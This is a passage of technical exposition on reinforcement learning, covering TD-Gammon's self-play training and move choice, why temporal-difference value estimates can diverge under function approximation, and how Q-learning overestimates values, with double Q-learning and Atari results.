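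If the estimated probability that White will win goes from 0.60 to 0.65 in one step, the error is 0.05. The program then adjusts the weights to raise its estimate for the earlier position and, by amounts that shrink by a factor of lambda with each step back, for the positions before it. It does this for each of the four outputs and adds up the changes.

At the end of the game, a final reward with one component for each of the four possible outcomes replaces the next estimate. Only this last error contains information about who won, because every earlier error is the difference between two estimates.

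The network chooses the moves for both sides from the first game. Its weights start out random, so both sides play randomly at first, and a game can last several thousand moves, whereas human games last 50 or 60. In the first few thousand games, the network learned to hit lone checkers, avoid leaving its own alone and build blocks, and it learned subtler play after several tens of thousands. A network with 40 hidden units and only the raw board as input played as well as Neurogammon after 200,000 games (Sutton and Barto put the number at 300,000). Boyan (1992) implemented the method independently for a master's thesis at Cambridge and confirmed Tesauro's results.

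### Matches against leading players

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the inputs. The result was version 1.0, so the program that played against leading humans did have some expert knowledge built in. From version 2.0 it also looked ahead to the opponent's possible rolls and replies before choosing between its best few candidates, and from version 3.0 it searched one step further. Tesauro's article and Sutton and Barto's chapter give these results:

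| Version | Games of self-play | Opponents | Games | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Several top players | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | 40 | −1 |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | 20 | +6 |

These are small samples for a game with dice. If two equal players played 40 games for one point each, the standard deviation of the net score would be about six points. Gammons and doubled stakes make it larger. The scores alone therefore cannot establish that version 2.1 was stronger than 2.0.

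Experts' analysis of individual moves is better evidence. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, who ranked among the world's ten best players, analysed dozens of the program's games and considered its positional judgement far better than his own. He checked difficult decisions with rollouts, in which a computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average scores. Sutton and Barto report that a larger rollout analysis, published by Tesauro in 2002, found that version 3.1 had a "lopsided advantage" over top humans in moving checkers and a "slight edge" in doubling.

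### Expected weaknesses and unexpected moves

For 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a checker from space 6 to space 5, which players call slotting. The opponent may well hit the lone checker, but if the opponent misses, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to split its two rearmost checkers, moving one from space 24 to space 23. In 1992 Robertie published a rollout by TD-Gammon in which splitting did better than slotting. A few top players tried splitting and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play. The tournament results matter as evidence because TD-Gammon had played the rollout itself, so a flaw in its play could have affected both its choice of move and the test of that choice.

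In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's play was half the same, but it used the other two 4s to move two checkers from space 21 to space 17. Experts would have rejected this because they considered space 21 the better defensive position. In TD-Gammon's rollout, its own play was better by nearly a tenth of a point.

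Asking experts what good play was, and assuming that the program played well, would not have predicted these moves, because the experts were wrong. Assuming optimality is useful only if someone can work out the optimal action, and nobody could do that for an opening position in backgammon. Once the network was trained, however, anyone with a copy could have found its move by running it on the opening position.

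Woolsey found TD-Gammon less reliable in technical positions, such as those where a player is bringing checkers home while the opponent still holds a space there. A human can calculate the chance of having to leave a checker exposed in such a position, but the network only estimates it. The web page *the neural net backgammon programs* (2001), which draws on Woolsey's findings, conjectures that the values of technical positions change less smoothly with the inputs and are therefore harder for a network to learn. The errors were usually small, since plausible moves in these positions differ little in value. Tesauro expected one more step of lookahead to remove many of them.

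Programs trained by similar methods could still differ in style. The same page includes Woolsey's comparison of TD-Gammon with JellyFish, a program that TD-Gammon inspired. TD-Gammon was better at long blocking battles and JellyFish at quick attacks, and each tended to steer towards the kind of game it played better. A possible reason, according to the page, is that a network that happens to handle one type of position better will win from it more often in self-play, which raises its estimates for positions of that type. This explanation is speculative, and according to the page, differences in style become minor at such a high level. But if the explanation is right, early accidents of training could shape an agent's later preferences even though the reward was the same.

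### Wrong values and good moves

TD-Gammon chose moves well even though its equity estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and master-level play often depends on much smaller differences. Tesauro's explanation was that the errors are correlated. The candidate moves all start from one position and change it only slightly, so the network receives similar inputs and its estimates are wrong by about the same amount. Most of the error cancels when the program compares two moves.

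Here is an invented example with two candidate moves, X and Y:

| Move | True equity | Network's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.22 | 0.35 | +0.13 |
| Y | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.14 |

Both estimates are far too high, but X still comes out ahead, by 0.03 instead of 0.04. If the errors were unrelated, the estimate for X might be 0.13 too low and the one for Y 0.14 too high. The network would then rate X at 0.09 and Y at 0.32, and the program would play the worse move. Writing e for the error in each estimate, the estimated gap is

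$$\hat V_X - \hat V_Y = (V_X - V_Y) + (e_X - e_Y)$$

so the ranking is right whenever the error for Y exceeds the error for X by less than the true gap. For a table, a safe condition was that every error is less than half the gap, which here means less than 0.02. The network's errors are more than six times that size, and it still chooses correctly.

Errors in the equity estimate do not cancel in this way in doubling decisions. Tesauro did not train the network to double. He added a formula from the 1970s that takes the network's equity estimate as its input, so the decision depends on the size of the estimate itself. Leaving aside the value of controlling the next double, a player should accept a double if the equity at the old stake is above −0.5, because refusing loses one point and accepting doubles the expected loss. Suppose the true equity is −0.56 and the network's estimate is −0.46.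 The program accepts and loses 1.12 points on average, when refusing would have lost 1. The same error of 0.1 in every candidate position would not have affected its choice of move. The web page on backgammon programs reports that TD-Gammon made mistakes of this kind. Woolsey confirmed that it accepted too many doubles in certain types of positions because it underestimated its chance of losing a gammon.

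For version 1.0, which plays whatever move its network rates highest, you can predict the program's move exactly from the estimates for X and Y. For later versions, you would also have to run the search. As forecasts of the score, both estimates are wrong by more than a tenth of a point, so good moves are weak evidence of accurate values. An operator who watched TD-Gammon move its checkers at master level and then relied on its estimates to set the stakes would have lost money in some positions.

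The predictor also needs the agent's own estimates or a very close copy. A second network whose estimates differed from the first's by up to a tenth of a point could rank X and Y in the opposite order, unless both estimates differed by nearly the same amount in the same direction.

### Why self-play worked

Self-play had a poor reputation before TD-Gammon. A program that plays only against itself may see a narrow range of positions and settle on what Tesauro calls a "horrible strategy" that still gives consistent results against itself. Researchers had found such failures in checkers and Go, which are deterministic games. If two copies of a program always open in the same way, neither learns how to respond to a different opening. Even a long, consistent record of their games would be little help in predicting how the program would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

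Tesauro thinks that the dice protected TD-Gammon from this. The program always played the move it rated highest, without the random moves of an epsilon-greedy agent, but the dice kept leading it into new positions. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to try every move, which the dice do not ensure. A move that the network rates too low can stay untried unless learning from similar positions raises its rating.

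The dice also help games end. Checkers move backwards only when the opponent hits them, so even random players eventually finish and receive the final reward. In a deterministic game, two untrained players might repeat a cycle of moves forever and learn nothing. Dice also make the values smoother, since a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the probability of winning only a little. The true value of a chess position is always a win, a loss or a draw, and a small change in the position can turn one into another.

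Tesauro's last reason is that the network learned simple rules first. In its first few thousand games, it learned rules such as that lone checkers are bad and blocked spaces are good. These rules are linear, meaning that each feature of the board adds a fixed amount to the position's value regardless of the other features. A program that uses only these rules already plays better than a typical human beginner. Later the network learned how a feature's value depends on context. For example, a block on space 7 helps early in the game but hurts once the player's other checkers are home.

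### The hill-climbing objection

Some of these reasons concern backgammon more than temporal differences, so a much cruder method might also have worked. Pollack and Blair (1998) tried one in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. They took a network with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero, and made a slightly altered copy by adding random noise to the weights. The two networks played a few games, in pairs with the same dice and the sides reversed. If the copy won enough of them, Pollack and Blair moved the original's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the copy's. This is hill-climbing, and it uses no temporal-difference error or gradient.

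After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best network won about 45 per cent. Ten further runs with the same settings produced only one competitive network, because the researchers had raised the number of wins required of the altered copy too early. When they waited to raise it until the copies were winning often enough, all ten runs succeeded.

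Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but was not essential, and that much of its success came from self-play and the nature of backgammon. They had their network play out many positions and found that, while the two sides could still hit each other, the probability of winning usually stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent. The network could therefore learn from the consequences of nearly every move, whereas in many other tasks an early blunder settles the outcome. They also trained networks against fixed opponents. Learning was slow at first against a strong opponent and tapered off against a weak one, and networks that played against themselves did better than those trained against either opponent.

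Tesauro replied in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998). Pollack and Blair had believed that their network was about as good as his 1992 network, but nobody had tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval until he did. His network with 20 hidden units, the closest match to theirs, won nearly 56 per cent of 10,000 games, and the one with 40 won 60 per cent. He calculated that the difference between 56 per cent and the 40 to 45 per cent that Pollack and Blair's network had won was equivalent to 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

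He hypothesised that hill-climbing had learned only the linear part of the game. Pubeval consists of two linear functions, so a network that had learned how context changes values should beat it. When he repeated their experiment, his best result was 41 per cent, and the weights were still very small when progress stopped. With small weights, the squashing function is nearly a straight line, so the network computes little more than a weighted sum of its inputs.

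The reply refutes the claim that the two methods reached similar skill, but not the finding that a network could start from nothing and win 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval without temporal-difference learning. That finding suggests that backgammon is unusually well suited to self-play. Temporal-difference learning is also not the only way to beat Pubeval. The abstract of *GP-Gammon* (2005) reports that a program produced by simulated evolution won 58 per cent of 1,000 games against it, although the method evolved the program itself rather than the weights of a fixed network.

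If much of TD-Gammon's success was due to the nature of backgammon, that success is a poor guide to how similar programs will do at other games. Tesauro warned in 1995 that simple linear rules would be less useful in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it. He also warned that deterministic games would need some added source of randomness. By 2001, the web page on backgammon programs described attempts to repeat the success in other games as discouraging by comparison. KnightCap, a chess program that learned by related methods, had done better than the rest but was far less impressive than TD-Gammon.

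## Why value estimates can diverge when a network replaces the table

TD-Gammon learned good play without the convergence guarantee that a table provides. When states share weights, correcting the estimate for one state can also change the estimate used as its target, and each correction can then increase the error.

### A target that moves away

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) works through an example devised by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, with two states and a single weight, w. The state s1 always leads to s2, and every reward is 0. The estimate for s1 is w and the estimate for s2 is 2w. Both true values are 0, so w = 0 makes both estimates exactly right.

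Suppose w starts at 1, gamma is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the program updates only s1. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the error is 0.8, and w rises to 1.08. In a table, the estimate for s1 would now be closer to its target. Here the estimate for s2 has also risen, to 2.16, which moves the target to 1.944 and increases the error to 0.864. Every further update has the same effect:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \big(1 + \eta\,(2\gamma - 1)\big)\,w = 1.08\,w$$

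After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value. Using a smaller learning rate or computing the target from an older copy of the weights, as the deep Q-network does, only slows the growth. With the shrinking learning rates of the convergence theorem, w still grows without limit because the sum of those rates is infinite. The growth stops only if gamma is 0.5 or less, since the target is then no larger than the estimate.

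Updating each state as often as the agent visits it prevents this divergence. Suppose that at each step in s2 the agent has a 95 per cent chance of staying there, and otherwise the episode ends. If the agent stays, the target is 1.8w and the estimate is 2w, so the update lowers w. A given error also changes w twice as much at s2 as at s1, because the estimate for s2 depends on w twice as strongly. An update at s2 therefore multiplies w by 0.96 if the agent stays and by 0.6 if the episode ends.

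An agent that updates every state on its path makes one update at s1, which multiplies w by 1.08, and at least one at s2, the last of which multiplies w by 0.6. Since 1.08 × 0.6 is about 0.65, w shrinks in every episode. An episode with 20 visits to s2, the average number, multiplies w by about 0.3. If the agent instead updates the two states equally often, w still grows, because the average update at s2 multiplies it by 0.942, and 1.08 × 0.942 is about 1.017.

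### Failures reported in the 1990s

Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) gave an example that became a standard test for off-policy methods. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. Under the policy whose values the program is learning, every state leads to the seventh, including the seventh itself. Each state has its own weight, and all seven share the eighth. The estimated value of each of the first six states is twice its own weight plus the shared weight. The estimate for the seventh is its own weight plus twice the shared weight. The eight weights can represent any seven values, so the features are adequate for the task.

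The program updates all seven states equally often, although an agent that followed the policy would spend nearly all its time in the seventh. Suppose gamma is 0.99, the seventh state's own weight starts at 10, and the other weights start at 1. The estimate for the seventh state is then 12, and the estimate for each of the others is 3. Each update at the other six states raises the shared weight, with an error of 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88. The update at the seventh lowers it, but with an error of only 0.12, counted twice. As the shared weight rises, it raises the seventh state's estimate and therefore the target for the other six, so the weights grow without limit.

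In the same year Andrew Moore and Justin Boyan, who had earlier reproduced Tesauro's backgammon results, reported that value iteration failed on simple control tasks when fitted functions replaced the table. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy take up a suggestion by Sutton and trace this and several other negative results to programs choosing which states to update without regard to how often the agent would reach them.

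Problems can remain even when training follows the agent's own path, because the agent changes its policy as it learns. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Neither the left door nor the room behind it gives any reward. The right door gives a reward of 1 and leads to a room that gives 2 more. With no discounting, the left door is worth 0 and the right door is worth 3. A single weight, w, determines the estimates for both rooms: 2w for the left and w for the right. The agent adds the reward at each door to the estimate for the room behind it, and takes the door with the higher total.

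While the agent goes right, w rises towards 2. Once w passes 1, the left door's total of 2w exceeds the right door's total of 1 + w, and the agent goes left. It receives nothing there, so w falls below 1 and the agent goes right again. With shrinking learning rates, w would settle at 1, but the agent would keep switching between the best door and the worst.

Geoffrey Gordon described behaviour of this kind in Sarsa in 1996 and called it chattering. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* (1998) lists Q-learning and Sarsa among the methods that, even on simple tasks, can diverge or alternate between the best and worst possible policies. Gordon later proved that the weights of Sarsa(0), and of the TD(0) form of TD-Gammon's method, may oscillate without ever settling but stay within a bounded region.

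### The 1997 convergence theorem

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD(lambda) converges with probability 1 under conditions that exclude both kinds of failure. The policy must stay fixed, and the program must update states in the order the agent visits them. The estimates must be linear, meaning each is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. No feature may be a weighted sum of the others, and the learning rates must shrink in much the same way as for a table.

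The limit is not always the true value function, since a weighted sum of the chosen features may be unable to represent it. A conference version by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, gives the same bound on the error:

$$\|\hat V - V\| \;\le\; \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\|\bar V - V\|$$

Here V is the true value function of the policy, V̂ is the limit of learning, and V̄ is the closest fit the features allow. When gamma is 0.9, the error of TD(0) can be up to ten times that of the closest fit. When lambda is 1, the factor is 1, so the method finds the closest fit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy take this as a strong hint that higher values of lambda give more accurate results, but they note that learning is often faster with lower values in experiments.

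The bars in the formula denote the root-mean-square error, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it. The guarantee is therefore weak for states the agent rarely visits. If the agent spends one step in 10,000 in some state, the estimate there can be wrong by 100 times the root-mean-square error without violating the bound.

The same weighting explains why the agent's own path matters. Learning can be treated as repeated rounds in which the program computes a target for every state, then fits the features to the targets as closely as possible. Computing the targets multiplies the distance between two value functions by at most gamma, if states are weighted by how often the agent visits them. The fit does not increase distances if it uses the same weighting. With a different weighting, it can increase them by more than the first step shrinks them. In the two-state example, a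 fit that counts only s1 would set w to 1.8 times its old value in one round, and the estimate for s2 would go from 2w to 3.6w. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse, that for any fixed distribution of sampled states, there is a task with linear features on which TD(0) diverges.

The theorem does not extend to nonlinear functions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example with three states, no rewards and a single parameter. The correct value of every state is 0, and as the parameter grows, the three estimates trace a spiral outwards from that point. Computing the targets moves a point on the spiral inwards but also rotates it, so the point on the spiral nearest to the result is farther out than the starting point. The estimates diverge even though the program updates the states exactly as often as the agent visits them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call the example "somewhat contrived" and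 treat it as a warning about nonlinear functions, not a reason to rule them out. They leave open whether the same could happen with neural networks.

TD-Gammon met only some of the theorem's conditions. It learned from the games it was playing, but its network was nonlinear and its policy changed with every update.

### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. According to Sutton's lecture slides, *Off-policy methods with approximation*, any two of these are fine together, but with all three the weights may grow without limit. This can happen even with linear features and fixed policies, and even if the program is given the rules of the environment. The claim about pairs holds only for linear functions, because the spiral example, which uses a nonlinear function, diverges without off-policy learning.

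A table restores Watkins and Dayan's convergence guarantee, but is impossible for a game like backgammon. Several papers in the mid-1990s proved convergence for restricted functions between a table and a network, such as those that divide the states into overlapping regions and learn a value for each region. These methods can be too coarse, since states in the same regions receive the same value even if they differ in ways that matter.

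Without bootstrapping, the program trains on actual returns. In the two-state example every return is 0, so each update at s1 multiplies w by 0.9 and each update at s2 multiplies it by 0.6. The weight therefore shrinks whichever states the program updates. But this Monte Carlo approach is slow, and it rules out tasks that never end. Josiah Hanna, in lecture slides for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, notes that bootstrapping also saves memory and computation. Returns also depend on the policy that produced them, so to learn about a different policy, the program has to give more weight to the episodes that the different policy would have been more likely to produce. If the program chose between two actions by coin toss for 20 steps, only about one episode in a million would match a given fixed policy throughout.

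An on-policy method such as Sarsa removes off-policy learning but keeps the network and the bootstrapping. In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) prove that Sarsa with linear features converges in finite tasks if the agent keeps exploring and its action probabilities change smoothly enough with the weights. Epsilon-greedy exploration fails the smoothness condition because its probabilities jump when a different action becomes the highest-valued. Boltzmann exploration can satisfy the condition, but only if it remains fairly random. As exploration decreases to zero, any such policy approaches the greedy one, and the guarantee no longer applies.

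An on-policy agent also cannot simply reuse old records. Hanna notes that off-policy learning lets an agent learn about several reward signals and several policies at once. Q-learning has this flexibility because it is off-policy and bootstraps, so adding a neural network completes the triad.

### Repairs and why few people use them

The ordinary update treats its target as a fixed number, even though the target depends on the same weights as the estimate. Baird proposed residual-gradient methods, which account for this dependence by using gradient descent on the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. In the two-state example, the difference at s1 is 0.8w, and its square falls only if w moves towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each residual-gradient update multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.936, whereas the ordinary update multiplies it by 1.08.

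Residual-gradient methods converge, but Baird showed that they may learn very slowly. For example, suppose a task has one state that always leads back to itself, with gamma at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each ordinary update multiplies the error by 0.99, while each residual-gradient update multiplies it by 0.999. Halving the error takes about 69 ordinary updates or about 693 residual-gradient updates. Baird therefore proposed mixing the two methods to keep the guarantee of convergence without losing speed.

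Another problem arises when the next state is random, because the squared error of a single step then includes that step's randomness. Removing this bias requires two independent samples of what follows the same state and action, but an agent acting in the world usually gets only one. *Online Off-policy Prediction* (2018) adds that methods based on Baird's error measure can converge to different and sometimes less desirable answers than temporal-difference learning.

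Gradient-TD methods, which date from 2009, are also stable off-policy with linear features, and they converge to the same answer as ordinary temporal-difference learning wherever that converges. They use a second set of weights to predict the temporal-difference error from the features. In the two-state example, this prediction approaches 0.8w at s1. The program uses it to correct for the movement of the target:

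$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,\big(0.8w - 0.9 \times 2 \times 0.8w\big) = 0.936\,w$$

The first term in the bracket is the ordinary update. The second is the product of the discount factor, the next state's feature (2), and the predicted error. The second term is larger than the first, so w shrinks.

*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) instead changes how much each update counts. With the right weight on each time step, the average update of linear TD(lambda) becomes stable off-policy. In the two-state example, giving enough extra weight to updates at s2 would make the average update stable.

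Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that few people adopted these methods in practice. Most of the methods had not been extended to nonlinear functions such as neural networks, and gradient-TD methods also have two learning rates to balance. Yao (2023) presents *Baird Counterexample is Solved* partly as an example of how to debug such an algorithm. The need for these methods probably also seemed less urgent once the deep Q-network had learned Atari games with all three members of the triad, although van Hasselt and colleagues found that its value estimates often grew far too large before shrinking again.

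A simpler repair is regularisation, which adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards 0. Manek and Kolter, in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, observe that designers of modern methods often assume this is enough to prevent divergence, and that it does prevent it in the standard examples. But the rewards in those examples are all 0, so the penalty also pulls the weights towards the right answer. When rewards are not all 0, a penalty strong enough to prevent divergence may also pull the estimates away from the true values.

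A more flexible function sometimes prevents divergence. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable parameter, u, to the two-state example, so that the estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values at first appeared to diverge but then converged to 0. Extra parameters do not always help, since Baird's example has more weights than states and still diverges.

### Conditions for linear Q-learning

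Many proofs of convergence show that the average update is a contraction under some measure of distance. Chen and Maguluri (2026) build much of their survey, *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, on this condition. A suitable measure is the largest error in any entry for Q-learning with a table, and the average error weighted by visits for on-policy prediction with linear features. Q-learning with linear features has no measure that works in every task, so researchers have looked for conditions under which one exists.

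Melo and colleagues give one such condition for an agent that learns while following a fixed policy. It compares the features of the actions the agent takes with the features of the actions that would be greedy under any possible weights. They call it "quite restrictive" in the corrected version of their paper, which changes the condition published in 2008. If the features have the same overall size for every action, the condition can hold only when gamma is below about 0.71. An ordinary table has features of this kind, so it fails the condition when gamma is 0.9. Q-learning with a table is still known to converge at that value, so failing the condition is not evidence of divergence.

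Lee and Lim (2026) apply control theory to Q-learning in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. For any fixed choice of greedy actions, the average update multiplies the difference between the weights and their final values by a matrix. As the weights change, the greedy actions change too, and the update switches to another matrix or a weighted average of several. The joint spectral radius of these matrices is the fastest long-run growth rate that any order of switching can produce. If it is below 1, the difference must eventually shrink.

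In that case the average update is zero at exactly one set of weights, and weights that follow the average update converge to that set exponentially from any starting point. Real updates are noisy, so with a constant learning rate the weights keep fluctuating. Lee and Lim show that the remaining average error is at most proportional to the square root of the learning rate, if the weights stay within a bound that does not depend on the learning rate. They don't need this assumption when the learning rate is small enough.

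The analysis requires a finite task and features that are not combinations of one another. It also assumes that the program draws state-action pairs independently from a fixed distribution that covers all of them, rather than following an agent whose policy changes. Even when the estimates converge, they may differ from the optimal values, because they are limited to what the features can represent.

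The two-state example has only one action, so there is nothing to switch between and the matrix is a single number. If the program draws s1 and s2 with equal probability, that number is 1.011, so the weight diverges. When there is a choice of actions, a joint spectral radius above 1 does not show whether the weight diverges. Lee and Lim give an example with one state and two actions, in which the update multiplies the weight by 0.397 when it is positive and by −1.304 when it is negative. The joint spectral radius is 1.304, because the definition allows the second number to apply repeatedly. But a negative weight becomes positive after one update and then shrinks towards 0.

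The condition is also difficult to check in large tasks, because there is one matrix for every way of assigning an action to each state. Lee and Lim's example, with three states and two actions, has eight matrices. A task with 20 states and two actions would have more than a million. Computing the matrices also requires the transition probabilities, which Q-learning was designed to do without.

Convergence can also depend on how far the weights move in each round, so either full refitting or Q-learning can converge on a task where the other diverges. Lee and Lim give a one-state task in which fully refitting the weight to each new set of targets multiplies it by 0.9, while Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 multiplies it by −4. In a two-state task, the full refit multiplies the weight by about −4, while Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the correct answer in one update.

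### Predicting an agent whose estimates do not settle

If the estimates do not settle, the reward is a poor basis for predicting what the agent will do. The agent with two doors receives rewards that clearly favour the right door, and it tries both doors plenty of times. However long it trains, it still goes left about one time in five if the learning rate is small, because a visit to the left room moves w about four times as far as a visit to the right room.

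An observer can still predict the agent's greedy action from its estimates. With the two doors, the observer only needs to check whether w is above 1. The estimates must be current, because weights from even one update earlier may give the wrong door.

Once the estimates diverge, they are useless as forecasts of reward. An estimate of 2,200 is easy to recognise as wrong if no reward exceeds 1 and gamma is 0.9, because no return can then exceed 10. The error with the two doors is harder to detect because both estimates stay near 2, which is plausible, while the true values are 0 and 3.

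The agent goes left about a fifth of the time during training, but that frequency is a poor guide to what it does afterwards. Once the developers stop the updates and deploy the agent, w no longer changes, so a greedy agent takes the same door every time. Whether that door is the best or the worst depends on the last few updates.

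## How taking the maximum inflates value estimates

Even when value estimates stay bounded, Q-learning tends to make them too high. Its target uses the highest estimate for the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is often too high by chance.

Suppose a state has ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and each estimate contains independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, and this inflated value is used in the target. The average is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred. If one action is better than the others by much more than the noise, its estimate is almost always the highest and the bias nearly disappears.

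### How the bias accumulates

Let b be the amount by which taking the maximum raises the value of the next state in each update. Discounting reduces this to γb in the target. One step further back, the target contains the estimate that is already too high, plus a new b from its own maximum. If the noise never shrinks, the total error approaches

$$\gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \gamma^3 b + \dots = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

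This is 9b when gamma is 0.9 and 99b when gamma is 0.99. In a task with no rewards, if every state has ten actions and the same noise as above, the estimates at gamma 0.99 end up about 152 too high. In a table with shrinking learning rates, the noise fades to zero and so does the bias, as the convergence theorem requires. A network of limited size usually keeps some error however long it trains.

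The bias changes the greedy choice when it affects some actions more than others, whereas adding 152 to every estimate would leave the choice unchanged. Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 0.3 or go on, with no reward, to the state with ten worthless actions, each of which ends the episode. Stopping also ends the episode, so its target contains no maximum and no bias. With gamma at 0.9, the target for going on averages 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, so the agent learns to go on and receives no reward.

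### Thrun and Schwartz's analysis

Networks had failed to learn in tasks ranging from robot control to chess, and Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this bias as a main cause. They assumed that errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. If n actions are equally good, the maximum is then too high on average by

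$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

They applied this to tasks in which the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. With gamma at 0.9, the true values along the best path are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, counting back from the goal, as in the corridor. With five actions and errors of up to 0.3, c is 0.2. In the worst case, where every update adds the full bias, the estimates are 1, then 0.9 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.08, then 0.9 × (1.08 + 0.2) = 1.15. They rise with distance from the goal, so a greedy agent may move away from it. This reversal occurs whenever gamma exceeds 1/(1 + c), which here is 0.83.

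A much smaller error can matter on a long path, because discounting leaves little difference between neighbouring values far from the goal. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that for a path of 60 steps with five actions, errors must stay below 0.0094, less than 1 per cent of the reward, even if the agent has learned every later value correctly.

They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With their best method of approximation, learning failed completely at a gamma of 0.98. This fits the theory but does not prove it, since a high gamma also slows Q-learning for other reasons. The value estimates are more direct evidence, because one of the less successful networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

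### Double Q-learning

Noise in the rewards can cause the same problem in a table. Van Hasselt demonstrated this with roulette in *Double Q-learning* (2010). The player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with a reward of 0. After 100,000 updates of every action, with gamma at 0.95 and learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, Q-learning valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. The bets are all overvalued by nearly the same amount because each one leads back to the same state, so every target contains the same inflated maximum. Walking away ends the game, so its target contains no maximum and its value stays correct at 0. A greedy agent would therefore keep betting. The convergence theorem still applies, but after 17 million updates in total, the estimates are still far from their limits.

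The error arises because Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the next action and to evaluate it. Double Q-learning keeps two tables, A and B, and tosses a coin at each step to decide which one to update. If the coin selects A, the update is

$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s,a)\,\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')$$

The update takes the action a\* from table A and its value from table B. If the coin selects B, the tables swap roles. In the example with ten worthless actions, B learned from different samples, so the action with the highest estimate in A is no more likely than the others to be overestimated in B. Its estimate in B is therefore 0 on average, which is its true value.

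When the actions are not equally good, double Q-learning underestimates the value of the best one. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and every estimate has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Table A ranks the worse action higher about 24 per cent of the time, so the value that table B supplies averages 0.76. The maximum of a single table's estimates averages 1.20. The true value is 1, so double Q-learning underestimates it by 0.24, which is slightly more than the 0.20 by which Q-learning overestimates it.

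Van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning converges to the optimal values under much the same conditions as Q-learning. In the roulette task, its estimates approached those values far sooner. On a small grid with very noisy rewards, it found much better policies than Q-learning within 10,000 steps, although its value estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate. As with TD-Gammon, the quality of the policy depended more on how the estimates ranked the actions than on their accuracy.

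### Measurements on Atari games

The deep Q-network computes its targets with an older copy of its own weights, called the target network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) uses this copy as the second estimator. Its method, Double DQN, differs from the deep Q-network only in that the current network chooses the next action and the target network evaluates it.

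They also proved that overestimation does not require random noise. If all m actions in a state are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least the square root of C/(m − 1). For ten actions and C = 1, that is one third. In one demonstration, they fitted curves to exact samples of the true values. The curves were wrong between the samples, and the highest of ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere.

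Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver measured the bias on Atari by averaging the network's highest estimate in each state it visited during training. They compared this average with the discounted rewards that the best policy collected when they ran it after training. The deep Q-network's estimates were too high in all 49 games. In Pong the excess was slight and the agent still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates became extremely high, and the scores fell as the estimates rose. Double DQN learned much more stably in both games. Since the two methods differed only in the target, this is good evidence that overestimation caused the decline.

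The table gives scores on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player's score is 100.

| Game | Deep Q-network | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 233 | 617 |
| Asterix | 70 | 180 |
| Double Dunk | 17 | 397 |
| Atlantis | 452 | 321 |
| Centipede | 63 | 21 |
| Median of 49 games | 93.5 | 114.7 |
| Mean of 49 games | 241 | 330 |

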